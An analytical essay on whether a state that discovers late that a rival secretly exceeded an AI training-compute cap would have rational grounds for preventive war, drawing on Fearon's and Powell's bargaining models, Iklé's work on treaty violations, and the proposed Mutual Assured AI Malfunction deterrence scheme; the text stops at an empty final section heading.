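# Preventive war incentives after late discovery of cheating on AI limits

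## What a late discovery of AI cheating changes

A state starts a preventive war when it expects a rival to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. Since 1945, governments have mostly considered such wars as a way to stop nuclear weapons programmes. Advanced AI could lead them to consider one if two states agree to limit AI development, one cheats in secret, and the other finds out too late to catch up by breaking the agreement itself. The state that complied then seems to have to choose between accepting a weaker position and using force. Whether it has any other option depends partly on why states fight at all and partly on AI.

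Suppose that two nuclear-armed states sign a treaty that caps the computing power either may use to train an AI model. Each declares its large data centres and admits the other's inspectors, and for a while the treaty seems to work. Then one state's intelligence service learns that the other state (the violator) has run an undeclared data centre for eighteen months and trained models there far above the cap. Those models now do much of the research for their successors. Engineers in the state that discovered the cheating (the discovering state) think they would need about eighteen months to reach the violator's current level, and the violator will keep advancing in the meantime. Although nobody has seen troops move, the violator's relative power has already grown (the completed shift) and will probably grow further (the remaining shift).

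If the discovering state attacked now, it would be using preventive force, meaning force intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preventive force ranges from sabotaging one data centre to waging a full preventive war. A preemptive attack, by contrast, targets a rival believed to be about to attack, and it requires evidence that the assault will come within hours or days. A preventive attack relies on a forecast of what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, years from now, so it may hit a state that would never have attacked.

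AI could blur this line in practice. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in November 2026 that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A state that found the hidden data centre and, a week later, the violator's agents in its own power grid might well believe that a strike would preempt an attack.

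### What the United States and China have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement to limit AI development, so neither has a cap to cheat on. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current talks began with a meeting in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the meeting, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Within days, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two official texts provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents (*U.S.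 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a November speech, Bessent outlined exchanges on pre-release model testing and serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that competition for the lead in AI would continue regardless (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A breach would be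 hard to define, let alone discover. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what they would contain or when they would come.

A real cap on AI looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national AI advisory committee, argued at a Hong Kong forum against restraining the country's AI sector unnecessarily, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, and the presidents are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and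 15 December.

The limits Chinese developers now face are American export controls, to which China never agreed. Washington requires a licence for data centres outside China to rent American chips to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that American chips would still supply about 65% of China's AI computing at the end of 2027, according to *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01. A Chinese firm that got round these controls would anger Washington, but it would not be breaking a bargain in which the United States had held back its own programme in return. The hypothetical treaty is such a bargain, and the discovering state has already held back its programme for eighteen months.

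### Why matching normally holds an agreement together, and why it might fail here

States do keep arms agreements, sometimes for decades, even though no world authority exists to punish violations. One reason is reciprocal matching: if one side exceeds the limits, the other does too, until the balance is restored. If a state secretly builds fifty more missiles than a treaty allows, it has an advantage only until its rival builds fifty more as well. Both have then spent the money, neither is ahead, and the treaty is gone. A government that can foresee this has little reason to cheat.

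For that to work, the other side has to find out before the gain is large, and it has to be able to cancel the gain by matching it. Missiles usually meet both conditions. They take time to build, a few extra ones rarely give a decisive advantage, and fifty new missiles on one side roughly offset fifty on the other.

A lead that compounds differs from one built by adding a fixed amount each month. To illustrate the fixed case with invented numbers, suppose both states start with an AI capability of 100, and the discovering state stays there while it keeps to the cap. If hidden work adds 10 a month, the violator reaches 280 after eighteen months. The discovering state then drops the cap and also adds 10 a month. Three years later the violator is at 640 and the discovering state at 460. The violator is still 180 ahead, but the ratio between them has fallen from nearly three to one to about 1.4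 to one, and the discovering state could close the gap with a somewhat faster effort.

If capability instead doubles every six months, because each generation of models helps to build the next, the violator has 800 against the discovering state's 100 after eighteen months. If the discovering state then matches that rate of doubling for three years, the two reach 51,200 and 6,400, and the ratio is still eight to one. The timing of detection also matters far more in this case. Had the discovering state learned of the programme after two months, the ratio would have been about 1.26 to one, and the violator would have gained little.

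It is uncertain whether AI development compounds like this. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who moderated the Hong Kong forum, said there that AI systems had already begun to help improve AI, as DonanımHaber reported. His claim is that the process exists, but it doesn't establish how fast it runs. Other forces work against a growing lead. Followers learn from leaders, even if only that something is possible, and they hire away staff and steal. Research may also get harder as the easy gains run out. The eight-to-one case is best read as what happens if none of this helps the discovering state much.

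A second difficulty is that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored in a file that can be copied to any disk. Training a model above the cap takes a large data centre and months of work, which inspectors have some hope of noticing. But once the violator has the weights, it can close the hidden site, apologise and return to full compliance while keeping the gain. If it cheated by copying someone else's weights, it gets the whole gain at once, so no inspection schedule could catch the gain while it is small. If the discovering state responds by training a matching model, the violator still has its file, and the training may take as long as the violator's original programme did. Stealing the violator's weights would be the fastest way to match it, if the discovering state could do so.

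Matching a violation is also more dangerous with AI than with missiles. The two states presumably capped training because they thought it dangerous beyond some point. If the state that discovers the cheating races to catch up, at best it restores the balance by taking the same risk a second time. A state considering cheating therefore has less reason to believe a threat to match. The strategist Fred Iklé warned in 1961 that detection alone would not deter a violator who expected no serious response.

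### Why fight when war destroys part of what is at stake?

If matching fails, a government that has lost ground may see force as its only remaining option, but war does not necessarily follow, because war is expensive and governments know this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines why states fight when, whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and save the cost. He sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave others to bear the costs of their wars, although he considers the latter very important in practice. He asks whether two rational states could still end up fighting.

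Everything the two states dispute can be treated as a single stake, which the winner of a war takes whole. If the violator now has a 60% chance of winning, and war costs each side the equivalent of 10% of the stake, fighting is worth 60 − 10 = 50% of the stake to the violator and 40 − 10 = 30% to the discovering state. Both are better off with a peaceful division that gives the violator more than 50% but less than 70%. This interval is the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, state A wins with probability *p*, war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so as long as war costs anything, some bargain exists that both states prefer to fighting.

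| Situation | Violator's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of war to violator | Value of war to discovering state | Violator's share under a bargain both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cheating | 50% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| After discovery | 60% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 50% to 70% |
| After discovery, with a much costlier war | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 20% to 100% |

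On these numbers, eighteen months of cheating shifted by ten points the range of settlements that both states prefer to war, but did not eliminate it. Before the cheating, both states were clearly better off with an even split than with war. Now an even split gives the violator no more than it could expect from war, so it can press for a larger share. The discovering state has suffered a real loss, but it would still do better to give up as much as twenty more points than to fight. If war costs each side 40% of the stake, which may be more realistic for nuclear powers, the discovering state would do no better by fighting than by conceding everything.

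The costs in this model are relative to the stake, however, so they depend on how large leaders think the stake is. A president who believes that the loser of an AI race loses everything will count a terrible war as a smaller fraction of what is in dispute. If the cost is 2% for each side, the range narrows to between 58% and 62%. A bargain is still possible, but negotiators have a much smaller margin for error.

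Fearon uses this result to challenge the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks simply because it expects to be weaker later. The rising power does not want a war while it is still relatively weak, so it has reason to offer concessions, now and later, that make peace the better deal for its rival. An expected shift in power is therefore not enough to explain a war without an account of what prevents that bargain, and Fearon identifies three possible obstacles.

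One reason bargaining can fail is that each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose the violator thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war, while the discovering state, which has never seen the hidden models at work, rates its own chance at 60%. If each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10% of the stake, the violator will hold out for 70% and the discovering state for 50%, and no division satisfies both. They could show each other what they have, but the violator may want to look stronger than it is to get a better deal, and demonstrating an attack to prove its strength would teach its rival how to defend against it. The discovering state also has reasons to bluff, so each side discounts what the other tells it.

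Another explanation is an indivisible stake, which the two sides cannot share. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which helped cause the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. He finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually pay each other or link one dispute to another. AI leadership could seem indivisible to anyone who expects the first state past some threshold to dominate all the others. Even then, the two governments could bargain over access to the models, chips or money, so the indivisibility would come more from what leaders could persuade people at home to accept than from the technology.

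The remaining explanation is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon traces rational preventive war to this problem. Suppose the violator, which has a 60% chance of winning a war today, offers a permanent even split, and both governments expect its chance to reach 80% within two years. By then it could expect 70% of the stake from a war, after losses, and no authority will be able to hold it to 50%. The discovering state can foresee this, and it has just learned that the same government broke a treaty. Whether that justifies war now depends on how large the remaining shift is compared with the losses from fighting. If the violator's lead has stopped growing by the time of discovery, this reason for war disappears, however large the lead is.

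## The case that further growth in the violator's power makes war rational

Fearon worked out the minimum future growth in the violator's power that would make fighting at once better for the discovering state than accepting the best peace on offer.

### How much growth is enough

Fearon divides the future into periods. In each period, the violator demands a share of a stake worth 1, and the discovering state either accepts the remainder or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on, but fighting reduces the discovering state's payoff by *c* per period, measured as a share of the stake. The violator would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> in every later period. Both states value a gain next period at a fraction δ (delta) of the same gain now, so with δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth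 9 now.

In the later periods, the violator has no reason to leave the discovering state more than the 1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c* it could get by fighting. The discovering state can work this out in advance, so it ignores any promise of a larger share.

In the first period the violator is still relatively weak and wants to buy peace. The most it can offer is the whole stake for that period. With δ = 0.9, the first period makes up 10% of the value of the whole future and the later periods make up the other 90%. In general the weights are 1 − δ and δ. The best peace available to the discovering state is therefore worth, per period on average,

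(1 − δ) × 1 + δ(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*).

Fighting at once is worth 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*. The discovering state fights if this is more than the best peace, and cancelling terms gives the condition

δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ).

Fearon's version is equivalent but has (1 − δ)² on the right, because he counts the cost of war as a single loss instead of spreading it over all periods.

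If a violator has a 60% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance next period, and war costs the discovering state 10% of the stake, then fighting at once is worth 1 − 0.6 − 0.1, or 30% of the stake, to that state. Under the best peace, the violator concedes the whole stake in the first period, which carries 10% of the total weight. In later periods, which carry the other 90%, the discovering state gets only 10% of the stake (1 − 0.8 − 0.1). That peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so the discovering state fights.

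The cost of war does little to deter the discovering state from attacking, because waiting doesn't spare it that cost. If it waits, the violator will later force it to accept a deal worth only what it could get by fighting at that point, minus the cost of war.

In Fearon's account, war can break out even when both states know the odds and each knows that the other would like to avoid it. The declining state may fight because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it considerable leverage over Washington. A violator with far better AI might likewise dictate terms on trade, territory or the next AI treaty without ever attacking anyone.

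### Why the speed of the shift matters

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell shows that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, coups and civil wars. Two parties divide benefits that arrive each period. Either can use force to secure some amount for itself, which wastes part of the benefits, and the amount each can secure changes over time. The party that is weaker for now has to buy off the stronger one. It can hand over everything in the current period, but it can credibly offer only the part of later benefits that it could not take back by force once it has grown stronger. If the total is less than the stronger party can secure by force today, bargaining fails.

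Write *B* for the total value of the benefits, and *M*<sub>V</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> for what the violator and the discovering state can each secure by fighting. Powell's condition for war is then

δ*M*<sub>V</sub>(next period) − *M*<sub>V</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>V</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(now)].

The left side is the one-period increase in what the violator can take by force. The right side is what the two states would save by avoiding a war now. War follows when power shifts too fast for concessions to offset.

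A period here is the time before the violator can make new demands. Suppose the violator's chance of winning a war rises from 55% to 80%, and δ = 0.9. If the whole rise happens in one period, the discovering state has a reason to fight unless war is quite costly. If the rise is spread over five periods, at five points each, the discovering state never has a reason to fight, because each period's concession can make up for that period's loss. At the first step, δ times the violator's next chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, which is less than its current chance of 0.55, and the same is true at every later step.

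Compounding AI progress would be dangerous because a lead that doubles every six months could turn into military power between one round of talks and the next. But if armies and industries take years to make use of better models, the military balance will shift more slowly than the models improve, and negotiators will have time to adjust the terms.

### Discovery partway through the shift

The discovering state usually learns of the programme partway through the shift in power. Suppose each state started with a 50% chance of winning a war, and the violator's chance will rise to 80% in the next period and stay there. Again δ = 0.9, and the violator cannot push the discovering state's share below zero.

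| Violator's chance of winning at discovery | Completed shift | Remaining shift | War is rational if it costs less than this share of the stake (violator keeps all that peace saves) | The same, if the discovering state keeps all that peace saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 25 points | 35% | about 9% |
| 60% | 10 points | 20 points | 30% | about 6% |
| 70% | 20 points | 10 points | 20% | about 1% |
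| 75% | 25 points | 5 points | never | never |
| 80% | 30 points | none | never | never |

The fourth column follows Fearon. If discovery comes at 55% and war costs 35% of the stake, fighting is worth 1 − 0.55 − 0.35 = 10% of the stake to the discovering state. Peace is also worth 10%, because that state gets the whole stake in the first period and nothing afterwards. It therefore fights if war costs less than 35%.

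The last column uses Powell's condition and assumes that war costs both sides the same. The figures are much lower because the two conditions treat the savings from peace differently. In Fearon's version, the violator makes all the demands, so it keeps whatever the two states save by not fighting. Powell's condition is met when even the most generous promise that the violator would honour rather than fight over could not keep the peace. As Powell points out, a state with more bargaining power has a larger cushion against an adverse shift. A war that costs 15% of the stake is therefore rational on discovery at 55% if the violator drives the hardest possible bargain, but irrational if the discovering state can keep most of the savings. Real negotiations would presumably fall between the two columns.

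In both columns, the case for war gets weaker as the completed shift gets larger, because the discovering state would have to fight at today's odds, which already include everything the violator has gained. A government is likely to feel the opposite, since anger will grow with the size of the deception. The completed shift worsens the terms the discovering state can get, but only the remaining shift gives it a reason to prefer war now to bargaining later.

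The "never" at 75% depends on the first period's concession being worth 10% of the whole future. If the discovering state is more patient, so that δ = 0.99, the violator can offer only 1% of the future before its power grows, and war is rational in Fearon's version whenever it costs less than 24% of the stake. The result also depends on the violator's final chance of winning being 80%. If the violator will instead end up certain to win, and δ is again 0.9, discovery at 75% makes war rational below a cost of 15%. The "never" at 80% holds for any δ below 1, because in that row the violator's power has already stopped growing.

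### What the discovering state thinks it is fighting over

Since *c* is a share of the stake, leaders can lower it by deciding that more is in dispute, even if the expected destruction stays the same. Suppose a war would do 30 units of damage to what the discovering state values. If the dispute is about markets and influence worth 60 units, *c* is 50% and war isn't rational in any row of the table. If the state's leaders come to believe that the violator could end their country's independence, which they value at 300 units, *c* is 10%. In Fearon's version, war is then rational on discovery at any level up to 70%.

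The risk of nuclear retaliation raises *c* further. If an attack carries a one-in-five chance of retaliation, and retaliation would do as much damage as the whole stake is worth, this risk alone adds 20 points to *c*. On discovery at 70%, that is enough to rule out war. The cost does not become relatively smaller when national survival is at stake, because a nuclear exchange could itself destroy the nation. To fight a nuclear power on this argument, leaders would have to believe that retaliation is unlikely or that they could keep the war limited.

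### When a completed shift could still lead to war

Powell describes a route to war that requires no further shift in power. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of armies and defences, yet a state facing a dangerous rival may have to pay for deterrence indefinitely. Powell cites a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the endless expense would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that his government might then have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

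A discovering state could face similar costs if it had to defend its power grid and nuclear command systems against the violator's models for decades. Powell finds that, for patient states and ignoring any advantage to the attacker, at least one side prefers war when fighting would destroy less than the two sides spend on defending the existing settlement. If they spend 6% of their combined resources on this, the war would have to destroy less than 6%, which is hard to imagine between nuclear powers.

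An advantage to striking first can also undo a settlement, even when the balance of power is otherwise stable. Powell treats this advantage as another shift in power, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike. If war destroys 10% of the stake, no division can keep the peace between patient states once attacking rather than defending raises each side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. AI-enabled cyberattacks might create an advantage of that size. Fearon doubts that such advantages cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had kept the peace until then with the same military technology. Fearon thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the range of workable bargains, which makes other problems harder to solve.

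The violator's demands could also restart a shift in power that had stopped. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. Fearon writes that the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A violator might demand that the discovering state hand over advanced chips, or stay under the old cap while the violator trains freely. Either concession would make the next demand harder to refuse. Small concessions need not cause war, because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go. Powell shows that the danger comes from a concession that sharply changes the odds of victory all at once, as giving up a mountain pass might.

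### How far the argument carries over to AI

The argument applies most strongly to AI if the first state past some threshold gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to achieve its aims against all other states and to stay ahead of them. Governments normally have some reason to keep their promises, since a state that breaks a treaty may lose trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could withstand those losses, so others would have even less reason than usual to trust its promises.

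Powell's analysis implies that there would be room for a deal even if AI leadership were indivisible. Two states with a 60% and a 40% chance of winning a war could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, so this is a commitment problem too.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to an open race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume, rather than argue, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because they want to show American advocates of a race what follows from their own premises. On those premises, a nuclear-armed rival would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres and chip factories to stop it.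 The rival would have to attack before the project was complete, because a decisive advantage would leave it unable to deter the United States afterwards.

Katzke and Futerman name three circumstances in which a state could pursue superintelligence without seriously risking such a war. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, it might deceive them about its progress, or they might think they had a good chance of winning the race themselves. Late discovery of cheating would remove all three. The discovering state accepted a cap because it took the technology seriously, it has found the hidden project, and it cannot catch up in time. If Katzke and Futerman's premises hold, this is when an attack would be most tempting.

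Katzke and Futerman offer little evidence that governments would act this way. They cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players did not risk the losses of a real war. They recommend a treaty, arguing that a rational state would cheat only if it expected the other side to cheat. In the hypothetical case, a state has cheated on a partner that was complying. The violator either wrongly suspected its partner or wanted superintelligence more than Katzke and Futerman suppose, and the discovering state cannot easily tell which.

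Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful. They note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they give reasons why the same might not happen over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Even so, they think these states might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve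 their successors faster and faster.

The treaty weakens some of these doubts. Two governments that have capped training can hardly dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and training far above the cap in a hidden data centre no longer looks harmless. The doubts about whether an attack would work and about nuclear weapons remain as strong as before. Rendall and colleagues also report that Fearon himself doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. If he is right, *p*<sub>2</sub> may never rise far enough to satisfy his own condition.

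### Where the assumptions may fail

The argument so far treats each state as a single person who weighs the national interest. Powell shows how war can appeal to a government even when it is bad for the country. Suppose the discovering state has a 40% chance of winning a war that would destroy 10% of the stake. The country does better with any settlement that gives it more than 36% than it would by fighting, and the violator would concede up to 46%, so both sides would prefer a settlement in that range to war. Now suppose that whoever is in office keeps 80% of what the country gets and the opposition receives the rest. If the current government has a 40% chance of staying in office after a settlement, but a 90% chance after a victory, it prefers peace only if the country gets more than about 61%, which is more than the violator would concede.

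A government that signed the treaty and then missed eighteen months of cheating could well be in this position, whether or not the violator is still growing stronger. By the same calculation, a government that expects to lose office over a war has reason not to start one.

Fearon's model assumes that the winner of a war decides everything from then on, an assumption that is harder to defend for AI. Suppose victory gives the discovering state the whole stake for only two periods, after which the violator has rebuilt its programme and imposes the terms it would have imposed anyway. On discovery at 55%, with the other numbers as before, war is then irrational however low its cost. If war costs 10% of the stake, it is rational only if the gains from victory last at least nine periods. The argument is therefore stronger for a war that would end the violator's programme than for a raid that would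 delay it, but such a war is far more likely to bring nuclear retaliation.

The discovering state must also forecast how far the violator's power will grow. Doubt about that forecast weakens the case for war less than one might expect. Suppose the violator's chance of winning is 55% at discovery and may either rise to 80% or stay the same, and that war costs 10%. In Fearon's version, fighting at once is still the better bet if the probability of the rise is above roughly 29%. Disagreement between the two governments about the forecast makes things worse. A violator that sincerely believes its progress is about to stall will see no reason to offer large concessions now, and the discovering state will read its refusal as bad faith.

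Better information may not prevent war either. Powell objects to the common view that states fight mainly because they are unsure about each other. Britain and France made repeated concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while they were uncertain how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and war became more likely. Discovering a hidden AI programme could have the same effect, since the discovering state learns something about the violator's aims as well as its capabilities.

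The historical record only partly supports this argument. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious even about 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He describes a nearly pure commitment problem. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was worth little because Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive made Berlin much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

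The argument also requires that the discovering state be unable to commit now to fighting later. Its bargaining power will fall because everyone expects it to give in to larger demands once the violator is stronger. Fearon notes that if it could commit now to fight at that point rather than give in, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack today.

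## The case for threatening force before anyone cheats

The best time for a state to commit itself to fighting over a violation is before the violator has grown stronger. Two states that sign a cap on AI training as equals could each announce what they will do if they find the other cheating. On this view, the state that discovers cheating must choose between using force and accepting a weaker position largely because it left its response undecided. The violator built its hidden data centre because it guessed that its partner would protest and then give way, and it had been given no reason to think otherwise.

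### What a violator can expect after detection

This argument goes back to Cold War debates about a nuclear test ban, most of which were about how to detect violations. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, held that a government must fear consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating. He examined four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts (2001) reassessed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

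Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short". Roberts gave the example of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council agreed unanimously that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, but within a few years some permanent members cared more about resuming the oil trade. A state that built the best AI models by cheating would also have something other countries wanted to buy.

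Iklé thought that sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also doubted that the injured country's government would keep them up, since it might value its long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. Roberts was somewhat more hopeful, because governments had learned to apply sanctions jointly and to aim them at particular companies. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea in the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But North Korea was small and isolated, and the violator here is a great power.

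Restorative military measures correspond to reciprocal matching. Iklé saw that they deter poorly even when they work. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a cheat wins if it escapes detection and, if caught, only returns to where it would have been without the agreement.

Governments can also be slow to give up their own restraint. In June 1985 President Reagan gave the Soviet Union more time to correct its arms-control violations and made future American restraint depend on Soviet conduct. He did not conclude until May 1986 that the Soviets had made no real progress, according to *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department. That delay mattered less with missiles than it would with AI. If a violator already leads by eight to one and doubles its capability every six months, eleven more months of restraint by the other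 side would raise the ratio to about 28 to one.

Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. He had in mind a "double sacrifice", in which the injured state would spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous military competition so that the violator might eventually lose more than it had gained. Roberts notes that mutual assured destruction was already on the horizon when Iklé wrote, which ruled out punitive military action. The threat to compete is credible if the injured state can win the competition. A state that starts eight to one behind in AI probably can't, so anyone who accepts Iklé's argument has to find another punishment, and the case for threatening force begins there.

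### How large the punishment has to be

Suppose that successful cheating is worth *G* to the violator, that the other state detects it with probability *q*, and that after detection the violator keeps a fraction *r* of the gain but suffers a punishment *P*. Cheating then has an expected value of

(1 − *q*)*G* + *q*(*rG* − *P*),

and it doesn't pay if *P* is greater than *G*[(1 − *q*) + *qr*]/*q*. With perfect matching, *r* is zero. If the violator's lead is permanent, *r* is one.

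| Chance of detection | Punishment needed if matching cancels the gain | If the violator keeps half the gain | If it keeps all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% of the gain | 150% | 200% |
| 90% | 11% | 61% | 111% |
| 99% | 1% | 51% | 101% |

If the other state can cancel a violator's gain by matching it, better inspection can almost replace punishment. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 99% cuts the punishment needed to deter cheating from the full value of the gain to about a hundredth of it. But if the violator keeps its gain after being caught, the punishment must be larger than the gain even when detection is nearly certain. Few penalties short of force would be large enough to outweigh a decisive strategic advantage, and even force might not be.

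The violator also discounts the punishment if it doubts that the other state would carry it out. If it thinks the chance of punishment after detection is one in four, the figures for *P* are four times as large. With a 90% chance of detection and a permanent gain, the threatened loss would have to be more than four times the gain.

### What standby capacity could repair

Before turning to force, the two states could try to make matching work better. Each could keep chips, power supplies and trained staff in reserve, ready to resume development as soon as it found a violation. If the discovering state first had to spend six months building a data centre, the violator's eight-to-one lead would grow to sixteen to one in that time.

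Standby capacity does much less about the lead that already exists. Suppose the reserve lets the discovering state double its capability every four months while the violator still takes six. It then gains one doubling a year, so closing an eight-to-one lead, which is three doublings, takes three years. Had it discovered the programme after only two months, when the ratio was 1.26 to one, it could have caught up in four months. A reserve is therefore a good response to cheating only when the cheating is discovered early.

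The cheating state's lead would come from better algorithms as well as hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by a factor of three each year. If a hidden programme kept up that pace for eighteen months while the discovering state did no such research, the discovering state would need about five times as much computation as the cheater to train an equivalent model. A small secret team would probably progress more slowly than the whole field has, but the discovering state could not gain whatever that team had learned by restarting its idle chips.

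Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Their draft treaty would let existing chips go on running existing models under inspection, so both states would in effect keep standby hardware. It would also ban most research into better general-purpose AI, so neither state could keep its algorithms up to date. The standby hardware would help an honest state recover, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also let a dishonest one advance faster. If states scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to intervene.

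### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose threatening the AI project itself. They argue that a state whose rival is racing towards superintelligence faces disaster, because the rival could either gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of the system and put everyone's survival at risk. They think the threatened state will disable the project rather than wait for the result. Once every government understands this, none should expect to finish such a project, so none should attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

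The threatened response would begin with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, which would slow the project without an open confrontation. If that failed, overt cyberattacks would follow, then physical attacks on data centres, and in dire circumstances wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, because burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

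They don't expect this deterrence to remain stable by itself. Each side would have to know what steps the other would take to escalate and believe it was ready to take them, or it might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Governments should keep advanced chips away from actors too reckless to deter, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The precedent for leaving them unfortified is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. States also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, which would require inspections, perhaps with AI systems that report only whether a site complies.

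Hendrycks and colleagues are scornful of voluntary pauses. They say that armed forces want the very capabilities a pause would forbid, that each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing the same, and that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. But they see a place for agreements, since a state that can threaten sabotage can use that threat to demand inspections.

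MAIM is a plan for stopping a project before it succeeds. In the hypothetical case, the violator has already trained models far above the cap, so an attack could at most interrupt further development or try to destroy the existing models. The threat therefore has to work almost entirely by deterring cheating before it starts. If it fails, the state that discovers the cheating must still decide whether to fight.

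### A treaty that authorises attacks

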